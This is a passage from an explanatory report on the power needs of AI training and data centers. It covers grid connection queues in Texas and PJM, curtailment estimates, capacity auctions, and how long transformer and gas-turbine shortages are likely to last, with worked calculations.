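The range is wide mainly because a modest difference in annual growth compounds to a fourfold difference over five years. It also depends on the starting point. Grok 3's cluster had a capacity of 150 MW, nearly twice the trend line's value, and starting from there would give about 8 to 31 GW.

The method also treats the three inputs as independent, though they probably aren't. A shorter run may reduce total compute unless the developer builds a bigger cluster. Developers may use the gains from 8-bit numbers to train larger models instead of saving power. For these reasons, EPRI also shows what happens if the past 2.2-fold growth simply continues, which leads to the bottom of the range. Announced plans for multi-gigawatt sites fit that end fairly well. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single site has been doubling every ten months,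 or growing about 2.3-fold a year.

EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it says it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030. Its 4 to 16 GW figure is an estimate of what continued growth would need, so someone who expects shortages to slow AI can still accept it. A 2024 Epoch AI study did examine supply and found that fourfold annual growth in compute was possible until 2030.

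The chip requirement is just as demanding. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the leading models of 2025. A thousand times Grok 3's compute is 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Using that much in a 200-day training run at 35% utilisation would take 66 million H100s, drawing 87 GW. If energy efficiency improved by 40% a year for five years, the power needed would fall to 16 GW, the top of EPRI's range. If chips also kept getting faster at the rate they did from the H100 to the B200, the run would still need 8 or 9 million. EPRI estimates that the $371 billion the largest cloud companies planned to invest in AI data centers in 2025 would pay for about 5 million B200s.

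### A small national share and an overloaded region

The United States has about 1,300 GW of generating capacity, so even a very large training run uses a small share of it. EPRI reports that xAI's original Memphis cluster drew 5% of the local utility's peak demand. The cluster drew 150 MW, which implies a peak of about 3 GW.

| Load | Share of US generating capacity | Share of Memphis's peak demand |
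|---|---|---|
| Grok 3's cluster, 150 MW | 0.01% | 5% |
| The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, 217 MW | 0.02% | 7% |
| Largest run in 2030, low end, 4 GW | 0.3% | 133% |
| Largest run in 2030, high end, 16 GW | 1.2% | 533% |

The same cluster is over 400 times as large relative to Memphis as it is relative to the country. Electricity reaches a site over particular lines and substations, so spare power stations in another state don't help if the lines in between are full. The national figure also overstates the available supply, because existing customers need much of the 1,300 GW at peak times.

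Training creates another local problem that the table leaves out. Newkirk and colleagues report that a single server's power draw can change by thousands of watts within milliseconds. The servers in a training run tend to change together, and these swings can disturb the supply to nearby customers, including hospitals. So even a utility with enough power for a new site may have to require batteries or other equipment to smooth the load.

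Developers could spread a training run over several sites. Google has reportedly built training clusters across distances of 15 to 50 miles. That may avoid the limit of a single substation, but sites so close together may still depend on the same utility or regional grid. Longer distances would help more, though they need extensive fiber-optic links and slow communication between chips. At the upper end of the projection, developers may have little choice but to use several sites. Ostrovsky notes that the largest US power plant has a capacity of around 7 GW, less than the 10 GW that a frontier run could need by 2030.

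### The demand from all AI and all data centers

The largest training run accounts for a small part of AI's power use. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run occupies about 2.5% of installed computing capacity while it is running. Power for frontier AI is on course to grow about 2.1-fold a year, compared with about 1.6-fold for all AI, so the share would rise to roughly 10% in five years. The largest runs could keep growing for a while even if growth in total capacity slows, because companies can move chips from other work. A record training run would therefore be poor evidence that the industry as a whole had no shortages.

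Estimates of AI's total power capacity have risen quickly. EPRI assumed in 2025 that AI had 10 GW of capacity worldwide and would pass 100 GW by 2030, with about half of it in the United States. Epoch AI later multiplied the number of chips sold by their power ratings and an overhead factor of 2.5, and calculated that running all the chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Some of those chips may not have been running yet, but growth of 1.6-fold a year from 30 GW would reach almost 200 GW by the end of 2029. Ostrovsky's overview gives 100 GW for the United States alone by the end of the decade if the trend continues.

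The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expects slower growth. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that all data centers, including those that do no AI work, will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI sites account for about 75% of the increase. In April, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projected slightly less, 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centers would use about 3% of the total.

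The IEA counts about 120 GW of data-center capacity today and expects another 120 GW before 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Running all 240 GW at full power all year would use about 2,100 TWh, twice the projected consumption, but sites run below full capacity most of the time.

The IEA's world total also doesn't show how concentrated data centers are in particular places. The IEA finds that the power demand of planned data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that the grids there can currently support, and it doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

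Forecasters should be careful about using the IEA's figure as evidence for or against a limit, because the agency has already lowered it to allow for shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) makes no such allowance in its US projection. It starts from expected shipments of servers and chips and calculates how much electricity the equipment would use. It estimates that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US consumption, and would use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. They would account for a third of the growth in US demand.

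The estimated range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5% to 15.3% of US electricity consumption, and the result depends heavily on how hard companies use the chips. If servers that run finished models are busier and draw more power when idle than the central case assumes, data centers use 782 TWh. If AI chips last four years instead of five, they use 590 TWh, which is less than in the central case. The central estimate is almost two-thirds of the IEA's world total, although an earlier IEA estimate put the US share of data center consumption at only about 45%. Some of the mismatch may come from the shortages that the IEA allows for, and some from differences in method.

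In April, the IEA projected that the electricity use of AI-focused data centers would triple between 2025 and 2030. That is about 25% a year, half the 50% growth of 2025 and close to the 21% to 26% of the British railway booms. If chips also improve by 40% a year and owners use them as intensively as before, AI computing would grow by about 75% a year (1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75). It would then more than double every two years, even with construction growing at roughly the pace of the 1840s railway boom.

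## Read a grid connection queue

Grid operators list every project that has applied for a connection. The totals are a poor guide to how much developers plan to build or how severe the shortage is, though reporters often quote them as evidence of one or the other. They can seem firmer than projections for 2030, which depend on assumptions about chips, efficiency and demand.

People also use the term "interconnection queue" for two different lists. Power plants and batteries wait in one to supply the grid, and large users wait in the other to draw from it. The two are easy to confuse in Texas, where they are almost the same size. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. *ERCOT Update*, by its chief executive (Vegas, 2026), reports that companies had applied by June 2026 to connect 463 GW of generation and storage and about 474 GW of large loads.

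That does not mean new supply will roughly match new demand. About 72% of the generation queue is solar farms and batteries. A solar farm reaches full output only in strong sun, and a battery has to charge before it can supply anything. Developers will also abandon most projects in both queues.

### The stages of an application

The company Galaxy has data center projects at several stages of the Texas process, so they are useful examples. For each one, the company began by submitting a request that stated the site and how much power it wanted. Until July 2026, a large user could join the queue just by filling out an information form, according to Texas Public Radio's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026).

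Engineers then carry out a system study, in which they add the project to a computer model of the grid and look for lines and transformers that would overload, both in normal operation and after a piece of equipment fails. They also need a dynamic model of the site, which describes how its equipment reacts when the voltage suddenly drops. ERCOT (2026) identified four groups of large loads that could together disconnect more than 3,200 MW during a fault, if every approved site grew to full size. Losing that much demand at once can destabilize a grid, much as losing a power station can.

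The study produces a list of upgrades, such as a new transformer or a rebuilt line, and the grid operator works out who must pay for them. Under ERCOT's *Batch Zero Interconnection Study Scope* (2026), each Texas project that needs study will also receive a maximum demand for each year. The first study covers 2028 to 2032. A 700 MW site might be allowed 200 MW in 2028 and the full 700 MW in 2031.

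At this stage developers have to put up money. Galaxy submitted its 700 MW Caspian project as one that needed no further study, but ERCOT provisionally decided that it needed more. Under the timetable that Vegas presented, a project reclassified this way must raise its financial security to $50,000 per megawatt, or $35 million for Caspian. That is less than 0.4% of the cost of building the project at Digital Realty's $13.3 million per megawatt. The requirement may deter a developer with no financing, but probably not a large company that wants to keep several sites available.

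Next, the upgrades are built. The site is then energised, meaning ERCOT allows it to draw power and the owner gradually increases its use. Galaxy's 830 MW Helios II received approval in January 2026, and the company expects to energise it in 2028, so even an approved project can wait two years or more for power.

Power plants go through similar stages, but engineers check whether the lines can carry electricity away from the site. *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025) notes that this process dates from 2003 and suited a system with fewer, larger plants.

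### Why one withdrawal affects the others

Suppose a substation can supply another 500 MW, and a new transformer would add 500 MW more. Three data centers apply in order: A for 400 MW, B for 300 MW and C for 300 MW. Engineers study each one assuming that those ahead of it will be built.

| Project | Result while A is in the queue | Result after A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| A, 400 MW | Fits | — |
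| B, 300 MW | Total of 700 MW, needs the transformer | Total of 300 MW, fits |
| C, 300 MW | Total of 1,000 MW, fits once B's transformer is in place | Total of 600 MW, needs the transformer |

When A leaves, the engineers must study both B and C again. B no longer needs the transformer, and C's developer, who had expected to pay nothing, now has to pay for it. If that cost makes C withdraw too, nobody needs the transformer.

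New projects and changes to existing ones can also make a study obsolete. ERCOT had built its process for 40 to 50 large projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, Texas Public Radio reports. Each transmission company studied its projects one by one, and Mondaq's *ERCOT’s Proposed “Batch Zero” Process* describes the repeated studies and backlogs that followed.

ERCOT's remedy is to study many projects together and divide the available capacity among them, starting with a group called Batch Zero. Power plant developers in other markets already go through similar group studies. A project that withdraws after a group study still changes the results for the rest, so ERCOT wants evidence beforehand that each project is real. According to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026), that evidence includes permits and a lease or deed.

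### Power plants in the queue

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compiles the generator queues for almost the whole United States. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the July 2026 edition of this data lists 2,061 GW of generation and storage seeking connection. That is about 1.6 times the country's existing generating capacity, but 10% less than a year earlier and below the peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. Developers withdrew more than 750 GW of requests in 2025.

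Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025, 75% had been withdrawn and 12% was still pending. If 13% of the present queue were built, it would add about 270 GW. The share built may be higher, because some of the weakest projects have already left the queue, whereas the 13% is a share of all the capacity requested, including projects that withdrew early.

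A second estimate starts with the projects furthest along, the roughly 536 GW with a draft or signed connection agreement. In the past, more than 40% of projects withdrew even after signing, so at that rate fewer than about 320 GW would be completed. Both estimates are large additions in nominal capacity, but much of it would be solar, wind or storage. Gas plants account for 253 GW of the queue, up 86% in a year.

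Plants that began operating in 2025 had requested a grid connection a median of five years earlier, Osmonbekov reports. In PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern states and the District of Columbia, the average was more than eight years, according to an analysis that Quartz cites. Both figures cover only plants that reached operation, and most of those applied before 2021, under different rules from the ones a plant applying today will go through.

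Some evidence suggests that the new rules work better. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, ordered reforms in 2023 to make grid operators study power plants in groups and to discourage speculative requests. Projects that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, down from 35 months in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Earlier withdrawals should mean fewer late surprises for the projects that remain.

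A data center that takes all its power from the grid isn't in this queue. The queue affects it indirectly, when its region has too few power plants to meet peak demand.

### The Texas requests

Large users in Texas had requested 63 GW by the end of 2024, according to Clean Power Press (2026), a site that relays trade reporting. The June 2026 total of 474 GW is about 7.5 times as much, and ERCOT estimates that data centers account for roughly 90% of it. The Texas grid's record for total demand is a little over 90 GW.

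Most of this queue cannot be a forecast, because ninety percent of 474 GW is about 427 GW, far more than the roughly 240 GW of data centers the IEA expects worldwide by 2030.

Duplicate requests explain part of the excess. A developer who wants one 500 MW campus can apply at three sites, adding 1,500 MW to the queue, and build at whichever gets power first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the requests to large technology companies shopping around in this way. If the sites are in different states, a single grid operator may never notice the duplication. Speculators also join without a customer or financing, hoping to sell their place in the queue later.

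ERCOT divides the requests by how far they have progressed. In its April report, ERCOT (2026) gave this breakdown of the 445.8 GW total.

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energise, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The 5.9 GW is the sum of the highest use each site has ever reached. ERCOT (2026) also reports the sum of each site's highest use within a single month, which was only 3,966 MW in June 2026. By then ERCOT had approved 8,926 MW to energise, so the sites were using 44% of their approved capacity at their peaks that month. Some of the sites are cryptocurrency mines, so AI uses even less.

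### Discounting the Texas total

ERCOT has had to work out how much to discount the queue in its own planning. In April 2026 its prescribed method forecast a peak of 368 GW for 2032, four times the record, and few people in the industry found this credible. ERCOT offered the state's utility commission two replacements, one based on how much past load had materialized and one based on the most advanced projects in Batch Zero. The commission chose the second in June.

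National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT provisionally sorted 496.5 GW of load in September. ERCOT placed 66.4 GW in "base load", meaning projects that are operating or have completed their studies, and 127.9 GW in "studied load", for which it must still decide how much the grid can serve. It left the remaining 302.2 GW out of the batch, so about 61% of the total drops out before any discount for projects that fail later.

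For the rest, we can use the rates that ERCOT applied in 2025. ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025) counted new data centers at 49.8% of the power they had requested. It also counted "officer letter" load, which has no signed contract but which an executive of the utility vouches for, at 55.4%. In ERCOT's *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), planners applied both rates to data centers without contracts:

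100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 ≈ 27.6 MW

The 55.4% figure probably understates the completion rate. It is the share of load due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025, so projects that were a few months late count the same as cancelled ones.

For a low estimate, assume that developers build only the base load and that its owners use 44% of their approved capacity, as in June. For a higher one, count the base load at 49.8% and the studied load at 27.6%:

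Low: 66.4 × 0.44 ≈ 29 GW
High: 66.4 × 0.498 + 127.9 × 0.276 ≈ 68 GW

These rough estimates are 6% and 14% of the September total, and neither is a strict bound. The actual figures could be higher, because AI campuses may use their connections more fully than existing sites do and some excluded projects will return in later batches. They could also be lower, because ERCOT is still checking for projects that don't qualify and has paused approvals to energise large data centers during a state audit.

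Even the discounted figures would mean fast growth for a power system. About 4 GW is already running, so the new load would be roughly 25 to 64 GW. If all this were operating by 2032 and added to a 90 GW peak, the peak would grow by about 4% to 9% a year. American electricity output grew by 7% a year from 1945 to 1973. Discarding around nine-tenths of the queue therefore still leaves growth within the historical range, though the national rate would be lower because Texas is an unusually attractive state.

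### Why a few hours matter so much

Utilities build for the hour of highest demand because supply has to match demand at every moment. Demand in the ERCOT area peaked at 82.8 GW in June 2026 and fell to 47.4 GW at its lowest. Generators produced 47,277 GWh over the month's 720 hours, an average of 65.7 GW. On average, then, demand was about 17 GW below the peak, even in a summer month. (Not all of that gap was usable, because solar farms that help at the peak produce nothing at night.)

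A conventional connection is "firm", which means the grid operator must be able to serve the site's full demand in every hour. A shortage in a few dozen hours a year can therefore block a data center that the grid could easily supply the rest of the time. An interruptible connection avoids this problem.

In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much load could connect on these terms. They examined 22 regional power systems that serve about 95% of US peak demand. In each one, they added a constant new load and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's historical seasonal peak. The curtailment rate is the share of its maximum annual energy that the new load gives up.

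| Curtailment rate | Equivalent hours of full shutdown per year | New load that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

Most cutbacks would be partial, so they would affect more hours than the table shows, but each would last about two hours on average. The 98 GW is close to Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW for all US AI by the end of the decade.

The Duke estimate covers generating capacity but not the power lines within each region, which the campus at Port Washington lacks. The 76 to 126 GW is also spread across the country, while developers want to build in particular places.

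In *Quantifying the hosting capacity value of workload flexibility for AI data centers*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) included the power lines. They simulated every hour of a year on a standard test grid with three data centers and calculated how large the sites could be before the network needed new construction. In their model, some computing can wait a few hours and some user requests can go to another site, but all the work must eventually get done.

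Without flexibility, the three sites could total 4,635 MW. Delaying work raised this by 21%, and moving work between sites raised it by 5%. Doing both raised it by 34%, to 6,232 MW. That gain is 362 MW more than the two separate gains added together, presumably because delaying work makes it easier to find an hour when another site has room. The test grid is artificial, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular percentage in a real region.

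### Whether operators will agree to stop

Data center operators often object that their chips are too expensive to leave idle. We can estimate the cost of idling them from EPRI's figures. If $371 billion buys about 5 million B200s, which need nearly 2 kW each, the equipment and buildings cost about $37 million per megawatt. Spread over five years, that is around $850 for every megawatt-hour the site could use. The true cost is somewhat lower because buildings last longer than chips. Wholesale electricity usually costs tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, so an operator who already has a firm connection will rarely shut down to save on electricity.

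A developer still waiting for power would lose less than five days of computing over five years at a curtailment rate of 0.25%, and about 18 days at 1%. Waiting one year for a firm connection would mean losing 365 days. On this arithmetic, the cost of idle chips is a good reason to accept curtailment, provided that doing so brings power earlier.

The objection has more force when the cutbacks are hard to predict. An operator may have promised users uninterrupted service, and a training run that occupies a whole cluster can't easily move to another site. Wu and colleagues' method also requires spare chips, because a data center that is always fully busy can't make up lost work later. Cutbacks will become more frequent as other flexible users join the same grid, so a developer would want a contractual limit on them. Batteries or backup generators could cover many short interruptions, at extra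 cost.

Grid operators have begun to offer such terms. ERCOT's new framework includes a route for large customers who agree to let the operator cut their power use when local lines are congested.

### What FERC has decided

States have traditionally controlled how electricity customers connect, while FERC has controlled the connection of most large power plants to interstate transmission. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked FERC to set national rules for users above 20 MW that connect directly to transmission lines. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority over connections, so the rules would mostly not affect the Texas queue of data centers, which is the largest.

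In a narrower ruling that December, FERC ordered PJM to create new forms of service for data centers that share a site with a power plant. One lets the customer reserve a limited amount of grid power. For example, a 500 MW data center beside a 400 MW plant could reserve 100 MW, so PJM wouldn't have to plan for the full 500 MW. The data center would then have to stay within 100 MW of grid power if the plant failed. FERC also told PJM to offer interruptible service, including a temporary version for customers waiting for upgrades.

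By the summer of 2026, FERC had issued a wider order on large loads. Interconnection.fyi's *Amazon Goes Nuclear in ERCOT, Virginia Weighs Overhaul to Transmission Funding* lists a proposal to auction connections and commentary on the order. On June 9, FERC also approved a faster track for connections in PJM. The new services and the faster track may let developers use existing power lines sooner, but they don't add new ones.

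### PJM's capacity auction

Connection queues list developers' requests, which cost little to make. PJM's capacity auctions measure scarcity better because they involve actual payments. PJM pays power plant owners to promise that their plants will be available in a future year, and sets the price by comparing the owners' offers with forecast demand plus a reserve.

The capacity price for most of PJM was about $29 per megawatt per day for the year beginning June 2024. In the December 2025 auction, for the year beginning June 2027, it was $333.44, the maximum allowed. PJM still bought about 6.6 GW less than its reliability standard required. The shortfall leaves it with a reserve of about 15% instead of the 20% it wanted, which raises the risk of blackouts if demand is extreme or plants fail.

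The price is unlikely to put off many data center developers. At $333.44 a day, a megawatt of capacity costs about $122,000 a year, less than 2% of the yearly cost of the computing equipment and buildings in the calculation above. The price matters much more to households and other businesses, which also pay it.

PJM's independent market monitor calls data center growth "the primary reason" for the high prices and tight supply, Quartz reports. In its 2025 forecast, PJM expected peak demand to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, about 30 GW of it from data centers. The auction buys capacity to meet forecast demand, so speculative projects in the forecast also increase the price and the shortfall. The error from such projects should be smaller than in ERCOT's 368 GW forecast, because the December auction bought capacity only about 18 months ahead and most data centers due by then would already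 have been under construction.

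## Judge how long transformers and gas turbines will stay short

A data center with an approved grid connection still needs transformers, and a developer who builds a gas plant instead needs turbines as well. Manufacturers of both have years of orders to fill. How long the shortages last depends on how fast the factories expand, whether demand keeps growing and how many of the orders are real.

### Why both machines take so long to make

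A transformer has two coils of insulated copper wire around a shared steel core, and the ratio of their turns sets the ratio of their voltages. If a generator produces 20,000 volts and the transmission line carries 345,000, the coil on the line side needs about 17 times as many turns. At a power station, this transformer is called a generator step-up unit. Large power transformers at substations link lines of different voltages, and much smaller distribution transformers serve streets and buildings.

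Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers design most of them for one particular site. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, dry the insulation in an oven, fill the tank with oil and test the finished unit at voltages well above its rating. If it fails, they may have to take it apart. The core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals reduce the energy lost as heat. Few mills make it, and pv magazine's *U.S. transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) reports that American manufacturers depend heavily on imports. The United States also imports an estimated 80% of its finished power transformers, according to Quartz, so its supply depends as much on factories abroad as on those at home.

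A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a generator. The largest models, called heavy-duty turbines, produce several hundred megawatts each. The law firm Foley & Lardner estimates that a 9.2 GW plant proposed in Ohio could need 24 to 30 of them. In a turbine's hot section, the gas is hotter than the melting point of the blades, so foundries cast the blades hollow, with narrow passages for cooling air, and often grow each one as a single crystal of metal. Only a few foundries can do this, and three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, make most of the world's large turbines. Foley & Lardner cites an analyst at the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie who blames much of the bottleneck on delays in these hot-section parts and a shortage of specialized workers.

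### Transformer waits, average and worst

Most published figures for the United States come from Wood Mackenzie. The ones below appear in Quartz and in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*.

| | Power transformers | Generator step-up units | Distribution transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait, second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 144 weeks | Shorter, and improving |
| Growth in demand, 2019–2025 | 119% | 274% | 34% |
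| Price increase since 2019 | 77% | 45% | Up to 95% |
| Estimated shortfall, 2025 | 30% | — | 10% |

No newer average seems to be public. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), an August 2026 newsletter, still uses the 128- and 144-week averages. In November, Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* reported that an order can take more than three years. That figure describes the slow end of the range, so it doesn't show whether the average has risen or fallen since 2025.

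Headlines often quote the longest waits. The PwC consultants cited by pv magazine gave four years as the longest wait for high-capacity units, which is 63% longer than the 128-week average for large power transformers and 44% longer than the average for step-up units. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest units, compared with 24 to 30 months before the boom. But 128 weeks is about 29 months, which falls within the old range, so comparing that range with today's average would show no change. Measuring a trend requires the same kind of figure for the same type of transformer at both dates.

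Even an accurate lead time overstates the delay to a data center, because construction can proceed while the equipment is on order. Global Data Center Hub estimates that construction takes roughly two years, or 104 weeks. A developer who orders an average large transformer on the day construction begins would wait another 24 weeks after the building is finished. Ordering six months earlier would remove that delay. Many buyers now do this, and some pay a premium for a production slot before they have chosen a site. Ordering early helps these buyers but lengthens the queue for everyone behind them.

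### How real is the transformer shortage?

If a 30% shortfall means that suppliers could meet 70% of demand, they would have needed to deliver 43% more transformers in 2025 to close the gap (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Demand growth of 119% in six years is about 14% a year. If demand grew at that rate for three more years, it would rise another 48%, and supply in 2028 would have to be 2.1 times its 2025 level to meet it (1.48 / 0.7 ≈ 2.1).

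The demand figure may be too high, because some buyers order the same equipment from several suppliers, much as data center developers apply for several grid connections. Suppose buyers order 100 transformers, factories can deliver 70, and 15 of the orders are duplicates. Real demand is then 85, the shortfall is 18% instead of 30%, and supply has to rise by only 21%. Nobody seems to know what share of orders are duplicates, but duplicate orders lengthen quoted waits until buyers cancel them.

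Procurement habits probably explain part of the transformer shortage but not most of it. Some brokers told Power Magazine that there is no real shortage, only buyers who look in too few places. They have a point about barriers between markets. GE Vernova owned half of the transformer maker Prolec until early 2026, and Utility Dive's *Prolec Acquisition* describes an agreement with the other owner that largely kept GE Vernova from selling its own transformers in North America. After buying the other half, GE Vernova took $800 million of American orders for its factories elsewhere in the first half of 2026, without needing a new factory. However, buyers already import most of their large transformers, and a 77% price increase over six years would be hard to explain if suitable units were going unsold.

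### Turbine prices and orders

Foley & Lardner cites Wood Mackenzie figures showing that turbine prices have risen 195% since 2019 and are heading for $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027. The rest of a power plant costs much more. *Supply chain bottlenecks threaten US data centre power ambitions*, a Wood Mackenzie discussion (Seiple, Hertz-Shargel and Flowers, 2025), reports that new gas plants cost $2,700 per kilowatt. A $600 turbine would be about 22% of that total, so halving its price would make the plant only 11% cheaper.

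Foley & Lardner also compare 110 GW of global orders with 60 to 70 GW of manufacturing capacity. The 110 GW is more likely one year's orders than the whole order book, because factories could fill 110 GW in less than two years and manufacturers are selling slots for the 2030s. If so, the order book grows by 40 to 50 GW a year even with every factory running at capacity.

Seiple and colleagues put the US share of this output at about 10 GW a year, counted by when the plants start operating. Fourteen utilities alone had committed to building 64 GW, which would take more than six years at that rate. Yet 10 GW is about a sixth of what the country added in 2002.

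### From an order book to a wait

An order book becomes a wait with one division:

wait = backlog / annual output

At the end of June 2026, GE Vernova (2026) had a backlog of 53 GW in orders it had accepted but not delivered. It had another 63 GW in slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the production schedule and signs the full order later. The company was raising its output from about 3 GW a quarter to 5 GW a quarter, or 20 GW a year.

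Firm orders only: 53 / 20 ≈ 2.7 years
Orders and reservations: 116 / 20 = 5.8 years

The longer figure is closer to what a new customer faces, because other customers have already reserved places ahead of them. If half of the reservations fell through, the wait would be (53 + 31.5) / 20, or 4.2 years. Reservations are more reliable than applications to a grid queue, since customers make substantial down payments on them.

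By the end of September, orders and reservations had reached 122 GW, according to GE Vernova (2026). Subtracting each year's planned output in turn gives a better estimate of how long these will take to fill than dividing by a single year's output. Dividing by 20 GW a year gives 6.1 years, which is too long because the company plans to produce 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. Dividing by 30 GW a year gives 4.1 years, which is too short because the company isn't producing that much yet. The table uses an assumed output of 24 GW for 2029, the same as planned for 2028.

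| Period | Planned output (GW) | Remaining from the 122 GW |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2026 | 5 | 117 |
| 2027 | 20 | 97 |
| 2028 | 24 | 73 |
| 2029 | 24 | 49 |
| 2030 | 30 | 19 |
| 2031 | 30 | None by about August |

The wait with the expansion is therefore about 4.9 years. This is reasonably consistent with the company's July statement that it would end 2026 mostly sold out through 2030 and with more than half of its 2031 slots taken. Individual waits vary because customers choose delivery dates to suit their projects and a few earlier slots may remain.

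Chief executive Scott Strazik said in July that a heavy-duty turbine could need another 18 months at the site after delivery before it runs. A customer joining this queue would therefore have power in early 2033. The company's smaller aeroderivative turbines, which are based on aircraft engines, can be running within about six months of arrival, and some customers use them until the larger ones are ready.

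The same calculation suggests that the queue will lengthen before it shortens. In December 2026, Strazik forecast at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, according to *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027*, MarketBeat's automated report of his talk. Planned output from 2028 to 2032 totals 138 GW, so delivering 150 GW would take 5.4 years, until about May 2033. The planned expansion would raise output by half but would not shorten the wait for a customer who orders at the end of 2027.

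New customers face a long wait because earlier ones have bought the output, not because the supply is small. The company plans to ship 73 GW of turbines from October 2026 to the end of 2029. Data centers held about 20% of its contracts in mid-2026, and at that share they would receive almost 15 GW. They would also get grid power from some of the turbines that utilities buy.

Order books are easier to find in dollars than in gigawatts, but dollar figures are a poor basis for this calculation. GE Vernova's total backlog in September was $197 billion, and about half of the July total was for services, some of which it will deliver over decades. Siemens Energy's record €136 billion backlog also covers more than turbines. Foley & Lardner reports that Mitsubishi Power is sold out through 2028, while The Next Web describes an order book of about five years. The two sources may be counting reservations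 differently.

### Why manufacturers expand cautiously

After the American gas-plant boom of around 2000, turbine orders collapsed, leaving manufacturers with far more factory space than work. Demand fell to unsustainable levels again before the pandemic. Seiple and colleagues reported in 2025 that manufacturers would not invest heavily unless they were confident of at least 20 years of steady demand.

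Twenty years sounds excessive when buyers are queuing, but it follows from ordinary profit margins. Suppose that a factory costs $1 billion, earns $120 million a year above its running costs, and has to return 10% a year to its investors. It pays for itself after n years, where

120 × (1 − 1.1⁻ⁿ) / 0.1 = 1,000

so n is about 19. If high prices raise the yearly earnings to $250 million, n falls to a little over 5. A manufacturer that already has five years of paid reservations can then expand with little risk, while one that expects prices to fall back soon still needs the longer period. Manufacturers also earn more per turbine while supply is tight, which gives them another reason not to hurry.

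GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output to 30 GW a year by adding machines and automation to its existing factories, using customers' down payments to fund the work. The company also expects to need the capacity for repairs. In July 2026, it had about 130 of its largest turbines running and 325 running or under contract. Each needs a major overhaul every four years, so the number of overhauls would rise from about 33 a year to 81 once all 325 are running. If orders for new turbines fell in the 2030s, the factories could make replacement parts.

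The caution has eased as orders have grown. In December 2025, GE Vernova (2025) expected to end the year with about 80 GW under contract and was working toward producing 20 GW a year. Seven months later, the target was 30 GW. An analyst on the July call recalled the company saying it might add capacity once its contracts exceeded five years of output. Having 150 GW under contract at the end of 2027 would equal five years of output, even at 30 GW a year. Strazik said in December that he saw no need for more capital to meet current demand, but he did not rule out going above 30 GW.

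### When the new capacity arrives

| Expansion | Expected date |
|---|---|
| GE Vernova, turbines, 24 GW a year | 2028 |
| GE Vernova, turbines, 30 GW a year | 2030 |
| Hitachi Energy, new transformer factory in South Boston, Virginia | 2028 |
| Prolec, now part of GE Vernova, larger transformer output | 2028 |
| Trench Group, equipment for 765,000-volt lines, Charlotte | Late 2027 |

Siemens has also raised its investment in a transformer factory in Charlotte to $421 million, pv magazine reports. GE Vernova has agreed to buy Trench for $9 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance*. Trench makes parts such as bushings, the insulated fittings that carry a conductor through a transformer's steel tank. The purchase does not add capacity the way a new plant making these parts would.

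Supply usually improves some time after new capacity opens. Strazik said new machines in the turbine factories take six to twelve months to reach their planned output. The company expects to have installed about 80% of the machines for its 30 GW target by the end of 2027, but it doesn't plan to reach that output until 2030. Castings, forgings and the remaining machines probably account for the gap. In July, Strazik linked the 2028 increase to castings and forgings that would arrive in 2027.

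Expanding production of one type of equipment can also reduce capacity to make another. Siemens Energy was converting a turbine factory to make large transformers in 2025, according to Seiple and colleagues, who took this as a sign that transmission equipment was even scarcer. Production of smaller, standard products is easier to expand. GE Vernova shipped about 9,000 units of one type of switchgear, the equipment that isolates faults, in 2025. It planned to ship about 10,500 in 2026, an increase of 17%, by adding shifts and automation.

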